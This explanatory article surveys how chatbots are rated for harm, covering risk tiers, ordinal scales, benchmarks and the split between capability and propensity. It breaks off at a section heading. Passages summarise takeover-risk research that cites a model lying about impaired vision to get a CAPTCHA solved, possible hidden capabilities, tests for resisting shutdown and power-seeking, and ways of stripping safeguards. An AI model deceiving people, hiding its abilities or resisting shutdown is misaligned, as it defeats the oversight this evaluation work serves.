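# Rating chatbots by the harm they could cause

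## What is being rated when a chatbot is called dangerous?

A harm rating is a grade, score, level or rank that someone gives to an AI system for the harm it could cause or does cause. Most systems that people rate this way are chatbots, which are programs built around a large language model that writes replies to whatever a user types and can increasingly operate other software. Companies rate their own models before releasing them, charities that advise parents rate the finished apps, and academic groups publish league tables. These raters often disagree about the same chatbot. Carelessness or bias may be the reason, but they may also have been rating different things.

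Suppose four raters grade a public chatbot on one scale from "minimal" to "unacceptable". A security tester uses a copy of the model that engineers have stripped of its refusal training, finds that a competent hacker can use it to break into a company network, and writes "unacceptable". An auditor sends several thousand ordinary requests under the normal settings, gets almost nothing harmful back, and writes "minimal". A children's charity opens an account as a fourteen-year-old, finds a companion mode that parents cannot switch off, and writes "high". A journalist searches news reports and court filings for people the chatbot has hurt, finds two minor cases, and writes "low".

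They may all be right, because each rated something different. The security tester rated the chatbot's capability with its safeguards removed, meaning what a competent person could get it to do. The auditor rated its default behaviour, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. The charity rated the product as released, including everything around the model: its features, age checks, parental controls and likely users. The journalist rated the harm recorded so far.

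Real products also get mixed grades. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall for teenagers in October of that year, although its maker, OpenAI, had by then added parental controls. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) found ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe for mental health support for teenagers. Its full assessment (2025) rated chatbots in that role "Unacceptable" on keeping children safe. Yet *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's models a B, or 67.5 points out of 100, where higher is safer. Its questions came from 19 public benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control over AI, and did not focus on lonely teenagers. The two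 grades are not perfectly comparable, since the B covers several models and came out almost a year after the "High Risk", but most of the gap probably comes from what each group set out to rate.

Emmerson and colleagues let visitors to their website, the Systemic Risk Index, see one such choice at work. A slider sets a weight *w* in the formula

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where *s* is a safety score from the behaviour tests and *c* is the model's score on an index of general ability. At *w* = 0 only behaviour counts. At *w* = 1 only the lack of ability counts. Take two invented models, one well behaved and able (*s* = 80, *c* = 58), the other badly behaved and rather weak (*s* = 50, *c* = 20). At *w* = 0 the able model leads by 80 to 50; at *w* = 1 it trails by 42 to 80, and the order flips at about *w* = 0.42. Nothing about either model has changed. (General ability is also only a stand-in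 for the ability to do harm, so even *w* = 1 does not quite give the security tester's rating.)

*Understanding AI Harms*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), helps to explain why such ratings differ. In its scheme, an AI harm has four components: an AI system, an affected entity such as a person or a company, a harm event or potential harm, and a link between the system's behaviour and that harm. If a child dials a random number on a phone that has an AI assistant and runs up a large bill, the first three components are present, but this is not an AI harm because the assistant's behaviour is not linked to the bill.

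Of the four raters above, only the journalist has a case in which all the components are present. The security tester has a system but must assume that somebody would get hold of it, choose a victim and succeed. CSET sorts harms by how much of this is already in place. Occurred harms have happened. Probable harms involve a deployed system that puts identifiable people at risk now. Implied harms are those that, on the evidence, could reasonably follow, though nobody can point to a deployed system and an imminent victim. Speculative harms depend on systems or conditions that do not exist yet. A children's charity deals mainly with probable harms, and a security tester often deals with implied ones.

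Another CSET report, which draws on recorded incidents, warns against looking only at the model, because some harm arises when people integrate a model into a larger system. Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarises a workshop whose participants wanted a related distinction between harmful outcomes, the mechanisms that produce them and the social setting in which a person uses the chatbot.

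### Hazard and risk

Risk analysts distinguish between hazard and risk, but in everyday speech both are called danger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A chatbot's willingness to explain how to make a nerve agent is a hazard even if the chatbot runs on a computer in a locked room. The size of the risk depends on who can reach the chatbot, what they want, and what other obstacles they face.

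Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, and likelihood is how probable it is. Many raters combine the two in a grid. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* uses five levels of severity, from negligible to severe, and five of likelihood, from unlikely to expected, and gives each combination one of five grades. A negligible harm is graded no higher than "Low", however likely it is. A severe harm is graded "High" if it is unlikely and "Unacceptable" at any higher likelihood.

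A grade of "high" can mean either a severe harm that is unlikely or a considerable harm that raters fully expect. A parent who knows only the grade cannot tell which it is, and might act differently in each case. The likelihoods are also less precise than the grid suggests. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) explains that risk assessors generally assign a likelihood level from the available evidence, expert judgement and experience, rather than estimating a statistical probability.

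Likelihood also needs a unit, such as per conversation or per week. A chatbot might do serious harm in one conversation in a million. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them had one conversation a week with this chatbot, it would do serious harm at least 700 times a week. With ten thousand users, it would do so about once every two years, though the rate per conversation would be the same. Common Sense Media accounts for this by considering how many young people a product reaches and whether a family can turn a risky feature off.

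Whether a hazard reaches a victim depends partly on safeguards and the release condition. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules a developer uses to try to stop a system from causing harm it is capable of. The release condition is how people get access: anyone may download the model, anyone may use it through the company's service, or only vetted customers have access. The release condition affects how well safeguards work. A developer that runs the chatbot on its own computers can filter requests and close accounts. Once it has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, anyone with the right skills can retrain the model until it no longer refuses and run it without the developer's filters. For a downloadable model, the security tester's rating with safeguards removed therefore comes close to describing what the public has.

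A rating can also measure uplift, which is how much more harm, or success at a harmful task, a person achieves with the chatbot than without it. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group the chatbot and a comparison group something else, often an internet connection. If 30 of 100 people complete a task with the chatbot and 20 of 100 complete it with a search engine, the uplift is ten percentage points. The same chatbot would probably look far more dangerous if the comparison group had no internet, and it might show no uplift if that group already had last year's chatbot. Developers sometimes use this last comparison when they describe how much risk they will accept. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

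### Ratings, rankings and thresholds

A rating in the narrow sense places one system on a scale, regardless of how other systems score. A ranking puts systems in order. A threshold is the score at which somebody has decided to act. People often confuse the three, which causes problems.

Readers can easily derive a ranking from a set of ratings. AINews' *Google Gemini Rated High Risk for Kids and Teens* lists Common Sense Media's grades: Claude minimal, ChatGPT moderate, Gemini high, and Meta AI and Character.AI both unacceptable. If ChatGPT's grade is updated to the "High Risk" it received in October 2025, it ties with Gemini, although Gemini is no better or worse than it was. But a reader who knows only that a chatbot came first of eighteen can't tell whether it is safe, because all eighteen might be terrible. Emmerson and colleagues chose absolute grades for their index so that a reader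 can interpret a model's score without reference to the others.

Common Sense Media currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures that a young user is in crisis. A chatbot that detects 94% and one that detects 40% both fall short of this threshold, which does not distinguish between them. AI developers use capability thresholds, which describe abilities that trigger stronger safeguards once a model has them. Such a threshold can be useful even when nobody can say how far beyond it a model is.

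### Why level 4 need not be twice level 2

Many harm scales have numbered levels, so people may do arithmetic with them. Whether the arithmetic means anything depends on the kind of scale, as the psychologist Stevens (1946) explained in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. The usual version is the Mohs scale, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* traces to a scratch test: a mineral that scratches another ranks above it. Diamond is 10 and corundum 9, but a scratch cannot show how much harder diamond is. This limit comes from the scratch test, since other tests of hardness do yield a ratio scale. A ratio scale, such as length or a count of eggs, has a true zero, and equal ratios on it mean equal things, so "double" makes sense.

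Stevens distinguishes scales by which changes to the numbers leave the scale intact. An ordinal scale survives any relabelling that keeps the order. Suppose raters give chatbot A level 3 for both fraud and self-harm, and chatbot B level 1 for fraud and level 4 for self-harm. A's average is 3 and B's is 2.5, so A looks worse. If the top level is relabelled 10 instead of 4, which an ordinal scale allows, A still averages 3 but B averages 5.5, so B looks worse. The averages depend on labels that somebody picked for convenience. For the same reason, level 4 need not mean twice as much harm as level 2. Level 2 might stand for one person in hospital and level 4 for a thousand deaths.

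Multiplying scores has the same problem. Engineers often score a possible failure for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. In radiotherapy, *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) acknowledges that phrases like "twice the risk" aren't formally valid when the scores are ordinal, and that very different combinations can give the same product. A death that almost never happens (severity 10, occurrence 1) gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (severity 2, occurrence 5) if both are equally hard to detect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one AI developer's framework that similarly multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score from 1 to 64, without making clear where the component scores come from.

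Velleman and Wilkinson dispute Stevens's rules in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting that people who apply his categories ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens himself granted that averaging ordinal data often gives fruitful results, though he said the error grows as the steps become more unequal. Averaging is harder to justify for harm than for leather quality, one of his own examples, because neighbouring levels of harm may differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

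There is also a good case for using only an ordinal scale. *AI Harmonics* (2025) favours levels such as minor, moderate and severe because they need only an order, and because it may be impossible to meaningfully quantify the distance between a psychological, a financial and a physical harm. Even a score that looks like a true quantity needs careful interpretation. The Systemic Risk Index gives marks for benchmark items and does not count injuries or attacks, so Meta's score of 33.9, almost exactly half of OpenAI's 67.5, does not mean that Meta's models would do twice the harm.

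### Agreement on the wrong thing

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose two raters each send a chatbot the same 200 openly worded requests for help with a poisoning, and both record the same 196 refusals. Their results are perfectly consistent, but if the chatbot gives the instructions to anyone who claims to be writing a detective novel, their refusal count is a very poor guide to how much the chatbot would help a poisoner.

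Ratings can be reliable even when they measure the wrong property. Macmillan Learning's textbook definition of reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance, where the rest of the total is error that varies from one measurement to the next. "True" here only means steady, so raters who steadily measure the wrong property have no variable error and a reliability of 1.

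Emmerson and colleagues used two language models to mark many of the answers in their index, and found that the models agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the marking, but it does not show whether the test items are good evidence of real-world risk, and the team acknowledges that reasonable experts may disagree about that. Readers seem to find this limit hard to see. When the team surveyed 21 people who had explored the website, 20 reported understanding what the score represents, but only 10 reported understanding what it does not represent.

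### Who asks for a rating

A developer deciding how strong its safeguards must be needs to know what the model can do without them. Rating the model's default behaviour would be circular, because the safeguards help produce that behaviour. Developers can make this decision without any attack on record. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

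Business buyers mostly need to know how a chatbot behaves by default. A bank that uses one to answer customers' letters will see that behaviour thousands of times a day, and has little use for a report on what a weapons expert could extract from a copy with its safeguards removed. The bank should also test its own finished service, given CSET's warning about integration. Parents need a rating of the product as released, with the settings their child will have. Common Sense Media accordingly tests with teen accounts and age protections switched on where it can. It considers only effects on children today, not possible future harms, so its "High" rating is no evidence either way about bioweapons.

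Lawmakers and regulators have the greatest need for a record of actual harm, since they must justify rules to the people who will bear them. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a report available to legislators in Virginia, calls for mandatory transparency so that independent scientists can find out how chatbots affect individuals and society. But Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remains limited for most risks. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades reported incidents from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic" in 13 categories, but "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, and the scale misses harm that builds up across many small events. A newly released chatbot has no record, so regulators who must act before harm occurs also need ratings of the harm it could cause. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of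 the general-purpose models it classes as carrying systemic risk to test them and to assess and mitigate those risks.

Researchers often need more than one of these ratings for the same chatbot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system evaluations, system safety assessment and downstream impact assessment as separate tasks. To find out whether capability in the laboratory predicts harm in the world, researchers have to rate the two separately and record which version of the chatbot each rating describes.

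## What scales and rankings have been proposed?

Most proposals for rating AI danger take their method from another field. Some are modeled on the scale astronomers use for asteroids, and others on the scores security consultants give to software flaws. Several were not designed to rate individual chatbots, so using them that way causes problems.

### Scales borrowed from natural hazards

The Torino scale rates the threat from an asteroid from 0 to 10, based on how likely it is to hit the Earth and how much energy the impact would release. The rating helps astronomers decide which objects deserve more telescope time. The physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed an AI version on the website Science 2.0, soon after he signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development.

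Dorigo lists seven threats, from disruption of the stock market to a superintelligence whose goals conflict with humanity's. He rates each threat's likelihood over ten years, thirty years and longer, in bands from "very low" (a probability of 0.0001 or less) to "very high" (0.5 or more). He also rates its severity as low if the effects stay local, medium if they seriously disrupt society, and high if they threaten humanity's existence. The two ratings together determine the index. A high-severity threat gets 10 if its probability is above 0.0001 and 9 otherwise. A medium-severity threat gets between 4 and 8, and a low-severity threat between 0 and 4.

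Ratings at the top of this scale depend almost entirely on severity. A threat with a 1 in 5,000 chance of ending humanity gets a 10, and so does a threat with a 60% chance, though the two would call for very different responses. A near-certain disruption of society can never reach 9. That may be a defensible view of extinction, but it's a value judgement that a reader who sees only the index won't notice. Dorigo calls his likelihoods arbitrary and his severity levels very debatable. He warns against allocating resources based on the index and sees it mainly as a way to start a discussion.

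The asteroid analogy also does not hold for chatbots. An asteroid has one orbit and one mass, and further observation narrows down its chance of impact. A chatbot might contribute to all seven threats alongside hundreds of other systems, and it has no separate probability of disrupting the labour market. Dorigo's index therefore describes none of the four things a chatbot rating can cover (capability, default behaviour, the released product or recorded harm). Anyone testing the index on a real chatbot would first have to decide how much of each threat to attribute to that chatbot.

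In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger propose a scale of six colours, from white to purple, meant to rate risks even when their probability is unknown. Where experts know the probability of a catastrophe over the next hundred years, that probability sets the colour. Where they don't, as with AI, the colour depends on how much prevention the risk calls for. Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red, full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, natural pandemics and global warming yellow, and asteroids green.

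Their argument is that the prevention a risk requires often depends very little on its exact probability. Two experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and 20% may well agree about what governments should do, and then they can agree on the colour too. The price is some circularity. A minister who asks why AI needs so much prevention learns nothing from the word "red" if the experts chose red because AI needs so much prevention. (AI developers' own danger levels, which tie a described ability to required safeguards, run into a similar problem.)

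One reader of Turchin and Denkenberger's online summary objected on different grounds, pointing out that some global warming over the next century is nearly certain, so the yellow grade must refer to an especially severe form that isn't specified in the label. Someone conceded in reply that moderate warming could have a very large accumulated toll, but suggested that a global catastrophe should be more like a single event. The same ambiguity affects chatbot ratings, because "manipulation" could mean one rigged election or millions of slightly worse decisions. A rater who doesn't say which could justify almost any colour. Turchin and Denkenberger, like Dorigo, rate kinds of risk, and they have not graded any particular AI system.

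### Tiers by expected harm

A risk tier links a band of risk to the response it requires. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened the meeting to lay the groundwork for a common standard. The paper bases tiers on expected harm, which depends on how bad a harm would be and how likely it is.

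Assessors start with the model's properties and trace how they could lead to harm. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, in numbers where possible, and place the system in a tier such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable". The developer then adds safeguards and the assessors grade the system again. If no safeguards reduce the risk enough, the developer should not release the system. Grading starts before training, based on forecasts of the model's capabilities, and continues after release. A newly discovered jailbreak, which is a trick for getting a model past its safeguards, can move a system into a higher-risk tier even though the system hasn't changed.

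Caputo and colleagues illustrate the cut-offs with a case in which an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm are both acceptable, while 95% and 5% are both unacceptable. If acceptability depended only on expected harm, the cut-off would lie between 0.85 and 0.95 of the small harm, and also between 0.01 and 0.05 of the serious one, so the serious harm would count for between 17 and 95 times as much as the small one. The percentages are only an illustration, but someone who thinks the serious harm is ten thousand times worse can see from them that the cut-offs are wrong, and roughly by how much. Nobody could work that out from the words "acceptable" and "unacceptable" alone.

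According to Caputo and colleagues, the estimates would be too uncertain to use for some harms, such as loss of control over an AI system and damage to fundamental rights. For these harms, they would have assessors write a set of representative scenarios, with the top tier for a scenario that comes true in full and lower tiers for one that comes true in part. Assessors would use capability only if the scenarios didn't work either. Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers, so that measurement error doesn't put a borderline system in too low a tier. The buffers should be wider where measurement is poor and for higher tiers.

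Developers have mostly relied on capability, which is the last resort in this scheme. Caputo and colleagues accept that capability tests will probably remain the baseline, but warn that tiers must reflect more than test results. The tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and they may miss abilities that are strong in some areas and weak in others. They also don't account for who would misuse the model or what obstacles those people face. Assessors should therefore estimate how likely attackers are to steal the model or get past its safeguards, and what they would do next. Companies are badly placed to find out what terrorist groups can do with AI, so governments might have to supply that information.

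Two copies of one model could then belong in different tiers if one runs behind a company's filters and anyone can download the other. The tier describes the released product, out of the four possible objects, with capability as one input. The memo doesn't place any existing system in a tier. It suggests starting with cyber-attacks, because organisations already report many incidents and AI will probably enable minor attacks on weak systems before major attacks on well-defended ones.

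Tiers often take the form of a risk matrix, like Common Sense Media's grid of severity and likelihood. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published a well-known criticism of such grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Cox mainly argues that a matrix can give the smaller risk the worse grade. Suppose one likelihood band runs from 1% to 10% and the next from 10% to 50%, and one severity band covers 10 to 100 deaths. A fault with an 11% chance of killing 11 people falls in the same severity band as a cyber-attack with a 9% chance of killing 90, but in a higher likelihood band. The fault therefore gets the worse grade, even though its expected toll is about 1.2 deaths and the cyber-attack's is about 8.1.

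Cox found that matrices do especially badly when likely harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare, as in this example, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many chatbot harms probably follow that pattern, since bad advice is common and catastrophes are very rare. Narrower bands reduce the error. Assessors who have numerical estimates can avoid it by comparing the estimates directly and using the grid only to present the result. Caputo and colleagues partly move towards this by asking that every category in their matrix correspond to a quantity.

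### A checklist for one catastrophe

A rater can also pick a single catastrophe and ask what a system would need in order to cause it. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, does this for an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world and use it disastrously. From earlier writing on the subject he takes six abilities: increasing one's own intelligence, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. The seventh item is dangerous goals. He puts them together in a deliberately simple model:

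R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

Here *R* is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, *P_T* is the probability that the system can take over given the six abilities, and *P_K* is the probability that catastrophe follows if it can. The formula separates capability from propensity, which many of the other schemes combine.

Baum then reviewed the published evidence on the language models of the time and found traces of all six abilities. In one often-cited incident, a model persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) by claiming to have impaired vision. The models were much weaker at planning. GPT-4 struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed, even after a hint about what form to use. In hacking and research, people used the models as tools, whereas a takeover would need models that act on their own.

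Baum concluded that the probability that those models could take over was low, perhaps very low, but not zero, since the evidence might be incomplete, the list of abilities might be wrong, and a model might be hiding what it can do. His conclusion is now dated because it concerns models from 2024 and earlier, but anyone can go through the checklist again with current models. He would be much more worried, for example, if existing models did most of the leading work on developing new ones.

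Baum doesn't let a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. He finds it hard to imagine a takeover by a system that can't strategise, however well it hacks. But he says his seven items may be neither necessary nor sufficient. He also leaves the form of *P_T* open because the abilities interact. For example, being good at manipulating people makes hacking easier. The result of the checklist is therefore a written judgement, not a score. It also covers language models as a class, so a buyer could not use it to choose between two of them.

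### Adding up a score

Other schemes do produce a score, often by adding up ratings. In one draft from an online forum, a rater scores an AI system from 1 to 4 on seven factors and takes a weighted sum. Physical safety, mental health and harm to vulnerable people each have a weight of 2. The ease of triggering harm by accident has a weight of 1.5. Legal consequences, weakness of safeguards and effects on society each have a weight of 1.

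Suppose chatbot A scores 4 on physical safety, which means a risk of death or permanent disability, and 1 on everything else. Its weighted total is 8 + 2 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 16.5. Chatbot B scores 2 on everything, which for physical safety means brief discomfort or minor injuries. The weights add up to 10.5, so its total is 2 × 10.5 = 21. B ranks as more dangerous than A, although only A puts anyone's life at risk.

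The problem is that adding ordinal scores, like averaging them, makes the result depend on the labels. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 10, A would total 28.5 and rank as more dangerous than B. Raising the weight for physical safety above 4.25 would also fix this case, but the same reversal would still occur for a chatbot that scored 4 only on mental health.

The draft also wrongly gives 30 as the highest possible total, when its weights produce totals from 10.5 to 42. No system can fall in the "low" band, which ends at 8, and a system that scores 3 on every factor gets 31.5, which is above the stated maximum. Trying the formula on a few real chatbots would probably have revealed these errors, but the draft reports no such test.

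Some published scores also treat the steps between levels as equal. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) converts low, medium and high severity into 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Three harmful answers of low severity therefore count as much against a model as one of high severity, other things being equal. The score also reduces the penalty for a harmful answer that comes with a disclaimer.

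One fix is to let the worst factor set the grade. A then gets 4 and B gets 2, and no relabelling that preserves the order can reverse this. The rule still works only if level 3 on one factor is about as bad as level 3 on another, so raters have to compare the factors when they write the levels. It also ignores every factor but the worst, so a chatbot that scores 4 on all seven factors gets the same grade as A, and a developer who fixes six of the seven problems sees no improvement in the grade. Raters can break such ties by comparing the second-worst factor, then the third-worst, and so on. One careless score of 4 is enough to ruin a grade, so raters have to be more careful than they would with a sum. For harms as serious as death, the worst-factor rule is still a better starting point than a sum, because good marks for legal compliance don't make up for a risk to life.

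### Scores from tests

Raters can also build a score from test results. Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots*, use an open-source program called Garak, which sends a chatbot batches of risky requests and records its failures. They multiply the failures by a factor that is higher when the user needs less effort to cause them: 1.1 if the chatbot misbehaves unprompted, 0.77 if a simple request is enough, and 0.44 if the user needs an advanced trick. Further multipliers depend on the industry and the users' age. The age multiplier is 1.5 for users under 18 or over 65, three times the value for those aged 18 to 29. The result is three scores from 0 to 10, for harm to the organisation that runs the chatbot, to its users and to other people. Each score is meant to reflect the worst type of failure, so the paper's text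 describes taking the larger of two sub-scores, but the printed formula takes the smaller.

Keeping the three scores separate avoids some of the problems of a single total. The team tried the method on three chatbots, each built on a small language model, that answered questions about a university's rules. In most of the tests, the chatbots wrote scam messages or malicious code more than 75% of the time. Yet their scores for harm to others were 2.5 to 3.0, within the "low" band, which ends at 3.9.

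The multipliers seem to be the cause. Five of the six published scores for harm to others fit a calculation that averages over the three levels of effort and then multiplies by about 0.77, presumably for the education sector. Chatbots rarely write scams unprompted, so the unprompted level, which has the largest multiplier, adds nothing to the score. If this reconstruction is right, a chatbot that wrote a scam every time somebody asked would score (0 + 0.77 + 0.44) ÷ 3 × 0.77 × 10, or about 3.1, and would still count as low risk.

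Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues justify the discount on the grounds that a user who provokes the failure shares responsibility for it. That makes more sense for a university worried about lawsuits than for a scam victim, who loses the same amount of money whether or not the scammer had to ask the chatbot twice. Their method rates a released product, with its instructions, sector and intended users, partly from the point of view of the organisation that runs it.

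*FUSE* (2026) multiplies how often a model answers by how harmful its answers are on average, using technical questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. GPT-3.5 answered every question with an average severity of 69.6 out of 100, so it scored 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers, but the rest had an average severity of 77.07, so it scored 68.98. Although the scores are almost equal, a persistent attacker would probably prefer DeepSeek's model, because he can ask again after a refusal and its answers are more harmful.

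The ranking also depends on what counts as a refusal, because some models return nothing. If an empty response counts as safe behaviour, Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest score in *FUSE*, at 58.27. If only explicit refusals count, its score rises to 73.02 and GPT-5.5 has the lowest, at 66.27. DeepSeek's model explicitly refused only 2.5% of the questions, so its score would then be about 75, clearly above GPT-3.5's. An empty response may come from a deliberate filter or a technical fault, and a fault might not prevent a harmful answer next time.

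Akiri, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, combine refusals and harmful answers in a Risk Severity Index, which they calculated for nine models using hostile prompts in 24 categories. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused most often, refused only 48% of the prompts. The team had refined its prompts against DeepSeek V3, which put that model at a disadvantage, and says that the index is useful only for comparing models. The index measures something between default behaviour and capability, because the safeguards were on but the prompts were designed to get past them. A different set of hostile prompts might have ranked the models differently.

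### Grades from benchmarks

The most developed grades for chatbots are based on large fixed sets of prompts. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* explains that half are public for practice and half are private for the official test, so that developers can't just train a model on the test questions. Testers send the prompts to a chatbot and record its replies, and a group of specially tuned language models flags the replies that violate a written standard. The chatbot then gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based on its share of violations.

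MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines most of its grades relative to a reference system. A chatbot is "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating replies as the reference system, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, of fewer than 0.1% violating replies. If a chatbot and the reference system both violate the standard in 2% of their replies, the chatbot is "Good". If MLCommons later chose a reference system with a rate of 1%, the same chatbot would drop to "Fair". This method adjusts the grades as the state of the art improves, but a buyer who compares grades from different years needs to know which reference system each one used.

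AILuminate comes close to rating default behaviour, but its prompts describe hazardous situations rather than sampling ordinary use. MLCommons has applied it to various public systems from leading vendors. In mid-2026 the English benchmark was still at version 1.0 and the Chinese one at version 0.5. AILuminate covers twelve categories of hazard but tests only single exchanges of one prompt and one reply, so it can't detect a chatbot that makes a lonely user more dependent over several weeks. MLCommons acknowledges that automatic marking adds noise where the criteria are subjective. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), people ranked the harmful outputs of three small models, and large models acting as judges showed only low to moderate agreement with them.

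In its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, introduced a dashboard with a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The index averages a model's scores on six tests, including tests of whether it refuses dangerous virology questions, lies under pressure, does harm in text adventure games, or is overconfident on difficult exam questions. When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the dashboard's tables for general ability, came ninth.

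CAIS tests all the models itself, so the comparison is fairer than one that relies on developers' own figures, but the average is harder to interpret. If all six tests count equally, a 30-point improvement on overconfidence raises a model's index score by 5 points, and so does a 30-point improvement on refusing virology questions. Few people would say the two improvements prevent the same amount of harm. The index also mixes propensities, such as lying, with the strength of safeguards, so a reader can't tell from a model's rank which of the two is the problem.

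Changes in an index need the same caution. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest Risk Index of any model rose within a year by 31% for cyber-attacks and 38% for biological risk. The rises may well reflect a real trend, but they don't show how much expected deaths increased. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses a more meaningful unit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to get past them reliably.

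Some well-known grades apply to companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+ in July, the best of nine developers, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The grade covers current harms as well as areas such as governance and information sharing. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. A secretive company with a harmless chatbot could do badly on this index, so a company's grade is not a reliable guide to its product for a parent or a business buyer.

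None of these proposals asks experts to rank named chatbots by the most harm each could do if a competent person directed it. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* comes closest, but it covers only one kind of harm. It calls for a reproducible evaluation of language models, biological design tools, DNA synthesis and possible countermeasures, because a chatbot's advice becomes more dangerous as the other tools improve. A chatbot's mark could therefore get worse because DNA synthesis had become easier, even if its developer had changed nothing.

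## How does what a chatbot can do when directed differ from what it does by default?

A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent whether or not it could give a correct explanation. The refusal shows only what the chatbot tends to do, so a rater has to get past it to find out what the chatbot can do.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction early on, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to use them harmfully, with harms in mind such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, political strategy and acquiring weapons. Their propensity tests would check whether a model seeks power or resists being shut down, and whether it withstands attempts by malicious users to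 access its capabilities. A bad propensity can therefore mean either giving in too easily to people who want to do harm or doing harm that nobody asked for.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give rough definitions. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the thing if it tried, unless conditions were unfavourable. Its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. Raters can study either one by looking inside the model for the processes that determine its behaviour, or by watching what it does, which gives four kinds of assessment:

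| | Looking inside the model | Watching its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Internal capability assessment | Behavioural capability assessment |
| **Propensity** | Internal propensity assessment | Behavioural propensity assessment |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that practically all useful assessments today are behavioural, because researchers don't yet understand the insides of models well enough. This makes capability and propensity hard to separate in practice, since raters have to infer both from the same outputs. When a model fails at a harmful task, the output alone may not show whether it couldn't do the task or wouldn't. (Capability tests can miss abilities for this reason among others.)

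### Degrees of direction

Directing a chatbot to do harm can take one sentence or a lot of engineering, so a rater testing what it does when directed has to decide how much direction to allow.

The mildest way to direct a chatbot is to type a harmful request. The share of such requests that it fulfils still reflects its propensities under its normal settings and safeguards. But this is different from the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong, because most people never make such a request.

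A persistent user rewords the request, invents an excuse, or breaks the task into parts that look harmless. How well this works depends on the chatbot's safeguards as well as its abilities. If he fails after an hour, a more patient or skilful user may still succeed.

The developer's engineers can turn off the filters and test a copy of the model without refusal training, so they don't need tricks. If that copy fails at a task, it is more likely to be unable to do it, at least with the tools and instructions the engineers gave it.

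Somebody who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its refusals and also train it on material it didn't know, so his copy may be able to do things that the developer's copy couldn't. As Shevlane and colleagues point out, a user can also supply some of the missing capabilities himself, or get them from hired workers or other AI systems. A capability rating therefore always depends on who the user is assumed to be and what resources he is assumed to have.

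### Two invented chatbots

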